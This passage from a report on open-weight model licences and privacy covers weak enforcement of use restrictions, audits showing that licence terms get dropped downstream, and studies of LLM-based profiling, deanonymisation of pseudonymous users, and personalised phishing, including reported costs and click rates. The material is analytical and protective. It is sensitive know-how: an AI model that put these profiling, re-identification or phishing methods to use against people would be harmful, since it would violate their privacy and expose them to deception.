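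None of this would help much with the depression model. A watermark has to be embedded in a passage of text, and this model outputs only a yes or a no. Reports from the public depend on somebody noticing the misuse, but a recruitment company could store the flags in a private spreadsheet, and applicants would learn only that they did not get the job. Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licensor can demand audits or regular reports when breaches are hard to detect, but a university group that gives its model away has no list of its users and too few staff to audit them.

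The best-known breach of a Llama restriction became public because the researchers responsible published a paper about it. Reuters reported on the paper in November 2024. The researchers were Chinese, and some worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight Llama model to gather and process military intelligence, and called the tool ChatBIT. Meta's policy forbids military use. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated the policy, and it played down the importance of one outdated model. A few days later it announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, which required an exception to the same policy.

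The case shows little about how useful Llama was to the Chinese army, since a paper about a prototype is not evidence of deployment. It shows more about how hard the restriction is to enforce. Meta had a clear rule and a published description of an apparently clear breach, but could only object. It had no practical way to withdraw the weights, and suing a foreign military institute would have achieved nothing.

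### What follows a breach

Cases against ordinary companies should be easier, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by 2025, even where the misuse was plain. Licences for image generators almost universally forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people have made such images, and no developer has sued them. McDuff and colleagues, also writing in 2025, likewise describe the clauses as untested in court.

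Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers avoid suing to enforce their terms because a lawsuit could backfire. This is a better explanation than cost, since these are some of the richest companies in the world. Many developers trained their models on websites whose own terms forbade it. If a developer persuades a court to enforce online terms strictly, website owners can use the precedent against it, and if it loses, every other term in its licence is weakened.

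Other legal routes look no more promising:

- **Takedown notices.** US law lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies. Meta sent such notices in 2023 to people hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama model, then gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. The procedure also presupposes a copyright.
- **Hacking law.** Since a Supreme Court decision of 2021, breaking a website's terms is not in itself a computer crime. Someone who removes safeguards from weights on their own machine is even further from hacking.
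- **Rules against breaking digital locks.** The Copyright Office takes the view that bypassing a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning in a way that avoids them, does not fall under these rules.
- **Damages for breach of contract.** The developer would have to show its own loss. When an employer misuses a depression classifier, the applicants suffer most of the harm.

A general weakness of use restrictions is that the people they protect are not parties to the licence and usually cannot enforce it. Enforcement depends on the developer, who has little to gain from it. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce terms against competitors long before they enforce terms that protect the public.

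Ordinary law can apply to people who never accepted a model's licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law. Data protection law may similarly restrict inferences about health.

Legislation can also strengthen a licence term. California's AI Transparency Act makes covered developers require licensees, by contract, to keep a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. But this requirement covers only labelling, and revoking a licence does not delete the licensee's copy of the weights.

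### What restrictions do without a court

Contractor and colleagues begin their case for use restrictions with the shortcomings of the alternatives. Companies publish ethical guidelines that nobody can enforce, and legislation takes years. A developer can attach a licence on the day of release, and may know better than any legislator where its model fails. They accept that a licensor must be prepared to go to court, but they expect much of the effect to come before any lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers who review the licence of every tool and tend to reject software whose terms the company might break.

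Henderson and Lemley partly agree. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they think a corporate user may back down even if it would probably win. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that no court would enforce. Machine learning researchers seem to take licence terms particularly seriously and often call it stealing to train a model on another company's outputs against that company's terms.

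Use restrictions best deter the people who cause the least concern. A hospital or a listed company will probably read the licence and may drop a project because of it, but an abusive former partner will not read it. Small companies that sell background checks fall in between, and whether a licence deters them probably depends on whether their customers ask about it.

Restrictions can also deter useful work. The Llama 3.2 terms forbid users from deliberately circumventing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. A group that tests how easily the safeguards can be removed from its own fine-tuned model might breach this clause. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage careful researchers without stopping malicious users, and that they give policymakers a false sense of security. They would prefer legislation to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

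On balance, a use restriction is worth including when it is specific and has few drawbacks, because it gives honest users a clear rule and gives the publisher a reason to refuse support or cooperation. It is a poor reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without it.

### European rules on open-source models

In the European Union, restrictions can also affect the developer's legal duties. The AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

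The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that open-source models are exempt from the EU AI Act's requirements to provide documentation and appoint a representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

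To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires large companies to get extra permission once they pass a certain number of users. Llama's licence, which sets that threshold at 700 million monthly users, therefore appears to fail. The Commission is more lenient about safety measures. Developers may verify users before granting access if they do not discriminate unfairly, and a licence with proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks may still qualify. A long list of forbidden uses like Meta's would be harder to defend, because licences generally should not restrict use beyond requiring attribution and comparable terms for later versions.

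The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its *General FAQ* says that enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026.

A group that fine-tunes a model needs the exemption only if it counts as a provider. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats it as one when the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A standard estimate of that computation is

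operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. For the invented example:

| | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
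| Threshold (one third) | | | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 8 billion | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning takes one hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the original model. To reach the threshold, the group would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 150 million, which would cost about $2.2 million at Thinking Machines' price for a model of similar size. Training only an adapter takes somewhat less computation than the formula gives, because the base weights stay fixed.

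The Commission's indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose is 10²³ operations. If the group neither knew nor could estimate how much computation the base model took, the Commission would use a third of that figure as the cutoff for fine-tuning. The group's fine-tuning would still fall short by a factor of more than 4,000. A group that passed the cutoff would only have to document its own changes and training data, unless the base model posed systemic risk.

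The open-source exemption therefore rarely matters to a small group. The invented group can restrict its model to non-commercial research without acquiring provider duties under these rules. Anyone who builds the model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, whatever licence the group chose.

The group can therefore choose restrictions by what they are likely to achieve. Meta's policy already applies to the base model, but its privacy clause depends on local law. The group could add a narrower term forbidding anyone to run the model on an identifiable person's posts without that person's consent. It could also require visitors to accept the term before downloading the model, and give an address for reporting misuse. A recruitment company's lawyers would then have a definite rule to consider, but someone determined to check up on a former partner could still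 accept the term and run the model in private.

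## What happens to licences and model cards in practice

A use restriction can only influence people who know about it, so its effect depends largely on whether each publisher passes the terms on. Researchers have checked this on a large scale by comparing models' licences with those of their sources and of the software built with them.

### Four audits

The audits share a basic method. A model's page on Hugging Face has structured fields for its licence, base model and training datasets, which researchers can collect automatically. To find software that uses a model, they search GitHub, the main code-sharing website, for programs that load it by name.

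Laufer and colleagues compared models with the models derived from them. The other three audits come from a group at Queen's University in Canada. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed popular models into applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether items labelled with permissive licences contain the documents those licences require. The most recent, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced whole chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that loads the model.

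| Audit | Sample | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it | Licence labels | 15.0% of labels differ |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links between a model and an application | Licence labels, using a table of which are compatible | 35.5% conflict |
| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | 28,724 chains with permissive labels throughout, out of 124,278 | Licence texts and copyright notices | 3.2% of models have both |
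| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 232,270 chains | Licence categories | 62.3% include an item with no declared licence |

### Missing licences and permissive labels

The owner of an item with no licence keeps all rights by default, so nobody downstream has clear permission to use it. Yet in the July 2026 audit, 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases, and one of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, reached 1,709 applications.

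The 62.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Jewitt and colleagues counted the label "other" as no licence, and some publishers use that label for a custom licence. The figure also gives popular models a lot of weight, because each combination of dataset and application counts as a separate chain. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for nearly 35,000 chains, or 15% of the total.

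Among chains with a known licence at every stage, permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Each category with heavier obligations survived in under 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains.

The 95.1% figure is weak evidence that developers respect permissive licences. In the 2025 audit, about nine in ten of the licences found in GitHub projects were permissive, so a permissively licensed dataset would usually end up in a permissively licensed application even if the developer had never looked at the dataset's terms.

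The February 2026 audit found that only 4.2% of the models labelled with a permissive licence contained the full licence text that MIT and Apache 2.0 require, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications, 74.2% had both. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the design of the two websites, since GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while Hugging Face publishers mostly just fill in a field. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 prominent ones, seven had both the text and the notice.

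Even when a model had both, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved its copyright notice. The researchers searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so they would have missed credits that were worded differently. Losing a use restriction matters more than losing an MIT notice, which probably carries little practical risk because a developer who chose MIT evidently wants people to use the model.

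### From base model to fine-tuned model

Most derived models keep the original licence label. Laufer and colleagues found a change in 15% of cases. Some of these are lawful, because a publisher may add restrictions to a permissively licensed model. But most went the other way, from company and other restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. When publishers replaced Gemma's old licence, they most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google required them to pass its restrictions on.

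Some of these errors are easy to make. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of methods for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, points out that Gemma 2's code is under Apache 2.0 but its weights are not. It lists the licence of every base model it used and warns that the Llama and Gemma terms still apply to anything derived from those models.

*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the release of a speech generator, F5-TTS, fine-tuned for Central Kurdish. The F5-TTS code is under the MIT licence, but its weights are for non-commercial use only, and the audiobook recordings used for training came with a ban on derivatives. The model card mentioned neither restriction, so a Kurdish company could easily have built a product on the model without learning of them.

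In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence fields empty. Where they could follow licences from model to model, they found 250 distinct sequences, of which 34.8% contained a conflict. About a fifth of the conflicts involved replacing a licence that restricts AI uses with one that does not. These percentages describe licence sequences and conflicts, not the share of models affected. They also built a tool that guesses missing licences from a model's technical files and tags. It was right 74% of the time, which is useful for research but not reliable enough for someone who needs to know the terms.

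### From model to application

Restrictions disappear much more often when a developer builds a model into software. In the 2025 audit, 85% of the conflicts between models and applications involved a model under a "machine-learning licence" and an application under a permissive one. The audits use "machine-learning licence" for terms written specifically for models, such as RAIL and Llama licences.

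The overall conflict rate of 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the same kind of links, the rate fell to 3.2%, because the table does not cover the rules in machine-learning licences.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, applied still broader rules to 12,180 GitHub projects and found at least one conflict in 52% of supply chains. These conflicts include some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, which software projects routinely mix, and, more seriously, models labelled Apache 2.0 but built on Llama 2. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the developers concerned, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time of publication. The other developers may have disagreed or not replied.

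The two audits that measured how often machine-learning licences survive this step got different answers: 0.4% in 2025 and 4.2% in July 2026. Several differences in method probably explain the gap:

- **Models.** The 2025 audit started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, whether or not they declared any training data. The July audit covered only models that list their training datasets, which 7.1% of Hugging Face models do.
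- **Applications.** The July audit calculated survival only for chains with a recognised licence at all three stages. It also used a method similar to that of the February audit, which had excluded GitHub projects that no user had starred. That filter removed about 60% of the projects, presumably including many abandoned experiments.
- **Counting.** The 2025 audit counted direct links between models and applications. In the July audit, an application counts once for every dataset behind its model, so a few careful developers who use a model with many datasets can raise the rate.

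The higher figure is therefore not evidence that developers have become more careful. In both samples, the label disappeared more than 95% of the time.

### What a missing label shows

A missing label does not prove that anyone broke the licence. The audits identify applications by finding code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Such a program often contains no weights and downloads them when somebody runs it. The MIT label on the program then covers only the developer's code, and the user gets the model from its original page, with the original licence.

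Jewitt and colleagues read machine-learning licences as requiring applications to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. On that reading, an application can carry an MIT label as long as it also includes the model's terms somewhere. The researchers scanned each project's licence and notice files for those terms, so they could have missed a link on the product's website.

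Labels also don't show whether developers obey the restrictions. A developer whose program only completes computer code might drop the label for a ban on surveillance without breaking the ban, while another might keep the label and ignore the ban. The audits do measure reasonably well whether the next user is likely to see the restriction.

### How a surveillance clause disappears

To see how a restriction gets lost, suppose the group in the invented example had chosen a different base model, whose licence forbids "military or surveillance applications" and requires publishers of modified versions to keep that rule. The quoted wording is Jewitt and colleagues' example of such a clause.

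1. The base model's page shows the name of the licence and links to the full text, which contains the clause.
2. The group publishes its depression model under the same label, as most publishers do. If it also includes the licence text, the clause is still there for anyone who reads it. If it fills in only the label, readers have to look the clause up.
3. A software developer writes a program that loads the depression model and scores pupils' social media posts every night. The developer publishes it on GitHub with an MIT licence, which says nothing about surveillance.

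A school that checks the program's licence now sees permission to use it for any purpose. The clause still exists two pages upstream, but the school has little reason to look.

The last step is also where the restriction usually disappears. StarCoder, a popular model for writing code, has a machine-learning licence. The July 2026 audit found 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a known licence of their own. Of these, 314 had dropped the StarCoder label.

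Better software might help. Copyleft terms survived the same step in 39.0% of cases, and Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for tracking copyleft for decades. No existing tool tracks licences from Hugging Face to GitHub. The researchers suggest that both sites show upstream licences next to a project's own and warn about conflicts.

If the school did see the clause, it might well follow it, even though the model's developer might be unable to enforce it.

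### What model cards contain

A model card could carry the warning instead, but cards also get shorter as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models on Hugging Face. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Popular models are better documented, at least on the surface. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

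| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching cards for keywords, some of them very common. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only promotes a model's "capabilities" would count. This may be why 256 of the 500 cards appeared to address these risks, while only 183 matched the keywords for harmful bias. When the researchers looked at what the cards said, they found many general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of what had been tested.

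Permissive licences partly explain the low figure for acceptable use policies. They cover 61.4% of the models, and a developer who imposes no use restrictions has no policy to mention. The Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the total, are a real problem because Alibaba has a usage policy for them but their model cards and licences do not mention it. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model could read everything on its page without learning that the policy exists.

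Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords in model cards (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards had many of these keywords, and Qwen's had few. The sample contains only very popular models, so popularity may still matter across Hugging Face as a whole. Almost every model in the top 500 has a card, compared with two-thirds of all models. But a research group cannot assume that a base model is well documented just because millions of people have downloaded it.

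### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that prioritises a model's origins over its benchmark scores, which are optional. The card covers the model's intended uses, the models that influenced it, the methods used to make it behave safely, its observed behaviour under misuse, and known gaps in testing.

The fields on upstream models are the most useful part for fine-tuning projects. They ask for the exact base model and version, and whether the publisher merged in other models. They also ask about models that influenced the new one without contributing any weights, for example by writing training data or scoring answers. Suppose the invented group returns to Llama 3.1 8B as its base and uses a larger Llama model to label some of the posts. It might write:

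| Field | Invented group's entry |
|---|---|
| Base model and version | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Model merging | None |
| Other models with an influence | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Type of influence | Wrote labels for training posts |
| Share of training data affected | 30% of labels |
| What the group cannot verify | Whether the larger model mistakes some groups' slang for signs of depression |

Anyone who modifies the group's model would have to update or replace its model card. They could refer to the group's card but not copy it word for word, and they should state which parts still apply. This would prevent publishers of fine-tuned models from repeating safety claims they have never checked, which is a common problem.

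Chae and colleagues accept that publishers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. The template's length is a more immediate obstacle, because it runs to several pages and many people who publish derived models currently write very little. Hugging Face could fill in some fields automatically, but only 29.6% of the models in the February 2026 audit's initial collection named a base model.

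The template also has fields for the new model's licence and acceptable use policy and for the base model's name, but none for the base model's licence. A publisher could fill in every field and still leave out an inherited ban on surveillance. The invented group should therefore add two lines near the top of its card. The first would name the Llama 3.1 licence and link to it, and the second would state in plain words that Meta's policy restricts inferring people's health. A developer who builds the model into an application could copy both lines into that application's documentation.

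## What it means to target an individual, and how well models do it

Targeting an individual means using a model to infer something about them, or to identify, select, influence or imitate them. A licence clause about inferring people's health covers only one of these uses. Models are much better at some of them than at others, and only one clearly depends on fine-tuning.

### Five acts

| Act | What the user gets | Example involving the invented depression model |
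|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A guess about a trait, such as health, age or location | A flag on one author's account |
| Re-identification | The real person behind a pseudonym | The name of a flagged author, found with another model |
| Selection | A short list drawn from a larger population | The flagged accounts among 1,000 job applicants |
| Tailoring | A message written to suit one recipient | A loan advert that plays on a flagged author's low mood |
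| Imitation | Text that passes as a particular person's own | A fake post in a flagged author's style |

The hypothetical model can only infer and select, because it outputs only a yes or a no. Its flags could still help someone who uses other tools for the other steps of targeting.

These acts often follow one another, but each can happen alone. A stranger can infer that a pseudonymous author is depressed without learning the author's name. Someone imitating a colleague needs that person's emails but may not infer anything from them. Inference and selection are the easiest to confuse. Inference produces a belief about one person, while selection uses such beliefs to treat some people differently from others.

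### Where research on groups ends

Researchers who estimate how common depression is in a region run the same model on the same posts as an employer, but they produce a percentage for the region, which nobody can use to learn about one author or treat one author differently. A workable test of targeting is therefore whether anybody could use the results, including any files the researchers keep, to do either.

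Under this test, some projects that report only averages still count as targeting individuals. If the invented group keeps a table of accounts and flags, it can select people from it at any time, and so can anyone who steals the table. An average for an office of four people reveals a lot about each of them. If a paper quotes a striking post word for word, readers may be able to find the person who wrote the post with a search engine.

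Suppose a charity runs the depression model on public posts and sends a helpline number to everyone it flags. The charity is targeting these people, because it infers something about each person's health and selects them on that basis, even though it means well and asks for nothing in return. Targeting is better defined by the act, without regard to motive, because the charity's list would be just as useful to an employer who got hold of it. Motive and consent matter when deciding whether the targeting is justified.

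The charity could also target less. It could show the helpline number to every visitor to a forum, which singles out nobody. Or the forum could automatically show the number to anyone writing a worrying post and keep no record, so that the writer is singled out only for a moment.

### Inferring traits

Attribute inference from writing is older than large language models, but researchers used to train a separate classifier for each trait, usually age or gender. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used 520 real Reddit profiles, annotated by hand with eight attributes, to show that general models could infer attributes without special training. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the models could work from clues in text they had not seen before, so they did not need to have memorised the posts.

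*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which several copies of a model divide the work of reading a person's posts. It works without a list of traits to look for. It found an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. More than half of the attributes were sensitive details, such as health or family troubles, that would not easily identify anyone. Fewer than 5% of the users had given an explicit identifier.

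Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the Reddit inferences by hand and agreed with nearly all of them. This shows that the posts supported the inferences, but not that the inferences were true, since the researchers did not know who the users were. To test against known answers, Du and colleagues used comments that a model had written to fit invented people. The table shows how often each method was correct.

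| Trait | GPT-4 with Staab and colleagues' method | GPT-4 with AutoProfiler | Llama-3 with AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 73.9% | 95.4% | 85.5% |
| Location | 80.0% | 88.1% | 81.3% |
| Education | 73.0% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Age | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.0% |
| Income | 66.7% | 75.6% | 50.0% |

The test does not include health among its traits, so these figures do not measure how well AutoProfiler would detect depression. It may also be easier or harder to infer traits from synthetic comments than from real ones.

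Speed and price matter as much as accuracy. Du and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 can build a profile in about 30 seconds for $0.59, while a person would need roughly an hour. Llama-3 is an open-weight model, so someone could also use it to build profiles in private.

Some traits are easy to guess because most people share them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could infer Australians' traits from the adverts they saw online. Always guessing "employed full-time" was right 56.7% of the time. Gemini beat guesses based on census data for nearly every trait, which is better evidence of real inference than high accuracy alone.

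People who post little are harder to profile, but models still guess at their traits. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could browse the web but were given only a username on X. It reports moderate to high accuracy for the age, gender, class and politics of 1,384 participants, checked against their survey answers. On 27 dummy accounts with little activity, the models relied on names and profile pictures, and their guesses showed gender and political bias. The dummy sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model with no posts to read can only guess from stereotypes.

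None of these studies fine-tuned a model to infer traits, but better software around the model made a large difference. In a test on anonymised tweets by public figures, GPT-4 could name 86% of the people from Llama-3's profiles when AutoProfiler used its full set of agents, compared with 60% without the full set. Fine-tuning can make a model cheaper to run and its answers more uniform, but withholding a fine-tuned profiler does not stop anyone from inferring traits with other models.

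### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Recall and precision measure how well a re-identification method works. Recall is the share of people sought that it correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its guesses that are correct. A method that guesses only when its confidence is high has high precision and lower recall.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The model identified 226 users correctly and misidentified 25, a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%, and mostly abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

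In a second experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared their method with an older one, based on the technique used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of the people and the older method found 0.1%.

The results depend heavily on how much a person has written. Lermen and colleagues also split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match them using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates gives only limited protection. On the Hacker News task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

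These figures probably overstate the danger to an average pseudonymous user. People who link their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most. Every person in the two Hacker News experiments also had a correct match. If a jealous partner searches for a secret account that does not exist, the search can only return a wrong match or none.

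The study includes one test on people whose identities a publisher had tried to protect. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and believe they got nine right and two wrong, though they could not fully verify this. Nine correct identifications would still be a poor result for a redacted dataset. The invented group should assume that deleting usernames from its training posts would not hide an author who had written a lot.

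These results all came from general models without fine-tuning. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% on the larger Hacker News task, so re-identification will probably improve as general models do. The depression model would add a sensitive guess about a person whom somebody had already identified, but it would not help identify them.

### Selecting people and the base rate

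Selection has a statistical difficulty that affects every rare trait. The invented model catches 80% of depressed people and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which makes it sound as if a flagged person is probably depressed. In fact, most flagged people are not. Among 1,000 people, of whom 5% are depressed, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
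| Not depressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged people who are depressed is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

The other 70% are false alarms. People without depression outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags.

A flagged person has a 30% chance of being depressed, compared with 5% for people overall and about 1% for someone who isn't flagged. That may be good enough for deciding whom to offer a confidential questionnaire, but it is a bad basis for a decision about anybody's job, schooling or insurance.

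What happens to the 95 people depends on how the flag is used. If the charity sends each of them a helpline number, some will feel embarrassed or watched, and most will delete the message. If an employer rejects everyone flagged, 95 people lose a job over an illness they do not have. Even if they learned why, they could show the flag was wrong only by disclosing medical information the employer should not have asked for. A school that stores the flags creates 95 misleading records that may stay with pupils for years.

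Correct flags can also do harm. The employer rejects 40 people who are depressed and may have told nobody about it. The charity would be wrong to assume that everyone left unflagged is well, since ten of them are depressed.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The model is right about 895 people in 1,000, or 89.5%, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950.

The 30% also holds only where 5% of people are depressed. With the same error rates, it would be 67% on a support forum where 20% of people are depressed, and 7% in a population where 1% are. Someone who runs the downloaded model on a new population therefore cannot rely on the 30% figure.

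Repeated screening adds to these errors. The school program described earlier scores pupils' posts every night. If its mistakes were independent from night to night, a pupil without depression would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag after ten nights. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because pupils tend to keep writing in the same way. Fewer pupils would then be wrongly flagged, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly, and staff might well take this as confirmation of depression.

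Errors also compound when someone combines acts. Suppose the employer flags pseudonymous accounts and then pays for re-identification at 90% precision. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only about 27% of the people it names are depressed.

Fine-tuning could help with selection if it reduced false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% would raise the share of correct flags from 30% to 46%. But selection does not require fine-tuning, since general models can also flag such posts.

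### Tailored persuasion

The largest trials give little support to the common fear that a model could talk someone into almost anything if it knew their age, politics and worries.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They tried three ways of personalising the model's arguments. In one, they told the model what the participant thought at the start and why. In the other two, they trained models on data that also included participants' demographic and political details. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one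 point.

Models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The same trial also fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations, which added 0.26 points, within the range of chance. Using a separate model to choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn added 2.32 points on average. That model was trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind. This method raised the 8-billion-weight Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A small open-weight model can therefore become more persuasive, but the gain comes mostly from giving everybody better arguments and hardly at all from knowing the individual.

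Other studies have mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponents, out-argued humans in roughly two-thirds of debates. A comparison with humans doesn't by itself show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from that information and how much from its skill at arguing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a review of the same literature, contrasts that result with large studies in which targeted messages did little better than strong generic ones.

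*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both. Anyone who tailors messages to inferred traits risks this, because some of the inferences will be wrong. For example, someone who wrote to the 135 flagged people as though they were depressed would be wrong about 95 of them.

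These experiments mostly used a few facts about strangers, so they do not rule out a larger effect from years of private messages, or from a model that someone has come to trust over months.

### Tailored phishing

Personal details help much more when the aim is to deceive. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and "spear phishing" means writing such an email for a particular recipient.

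For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Language models wrote the personalised emails using public information about each recipient.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalised by language models | 10.0% |
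| Personalised by people | 24.2% |

Personalising an email with a model cost about three cents. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own machines, without special tuning or any attempt to find the best set-up, so they regard 10.0% as a lower bound.

In a smaller trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no gap between models and human experts. It divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. Each group had only about 25 people, so one more click changes a result by four points, and the exact tie is weak evidence that models and experts are equally effective. The university trial is the better guide to click rates in ordinary life, because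 its recipients were dealing with their normal email. In both trials, the targeted emails had a much higher click rate than the less personal emails used for comparison.

Details about a person have to be right to be useful. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate emails that contained up to four levels of information about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would say they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the first level to the fourth. But participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong, vague or unlikely to come up in an email. They also knew that every message was fake, so their answers show which details seem convincing, not how many people would fall for such emails.

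The contrast with political persuasion may arise because a correct detail about the recipient makes the sender of a phishing email seem genuine, while knowing a listener's age doesn't make an argument about taxes any sounder.

Fine-tuning seems optional here too. Czybik and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which emails from fine-tuned models often looked more credible, but those emails were generic. Their own results show that general open-weight models can already more than double the click rate.

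### Imitating one person's writing

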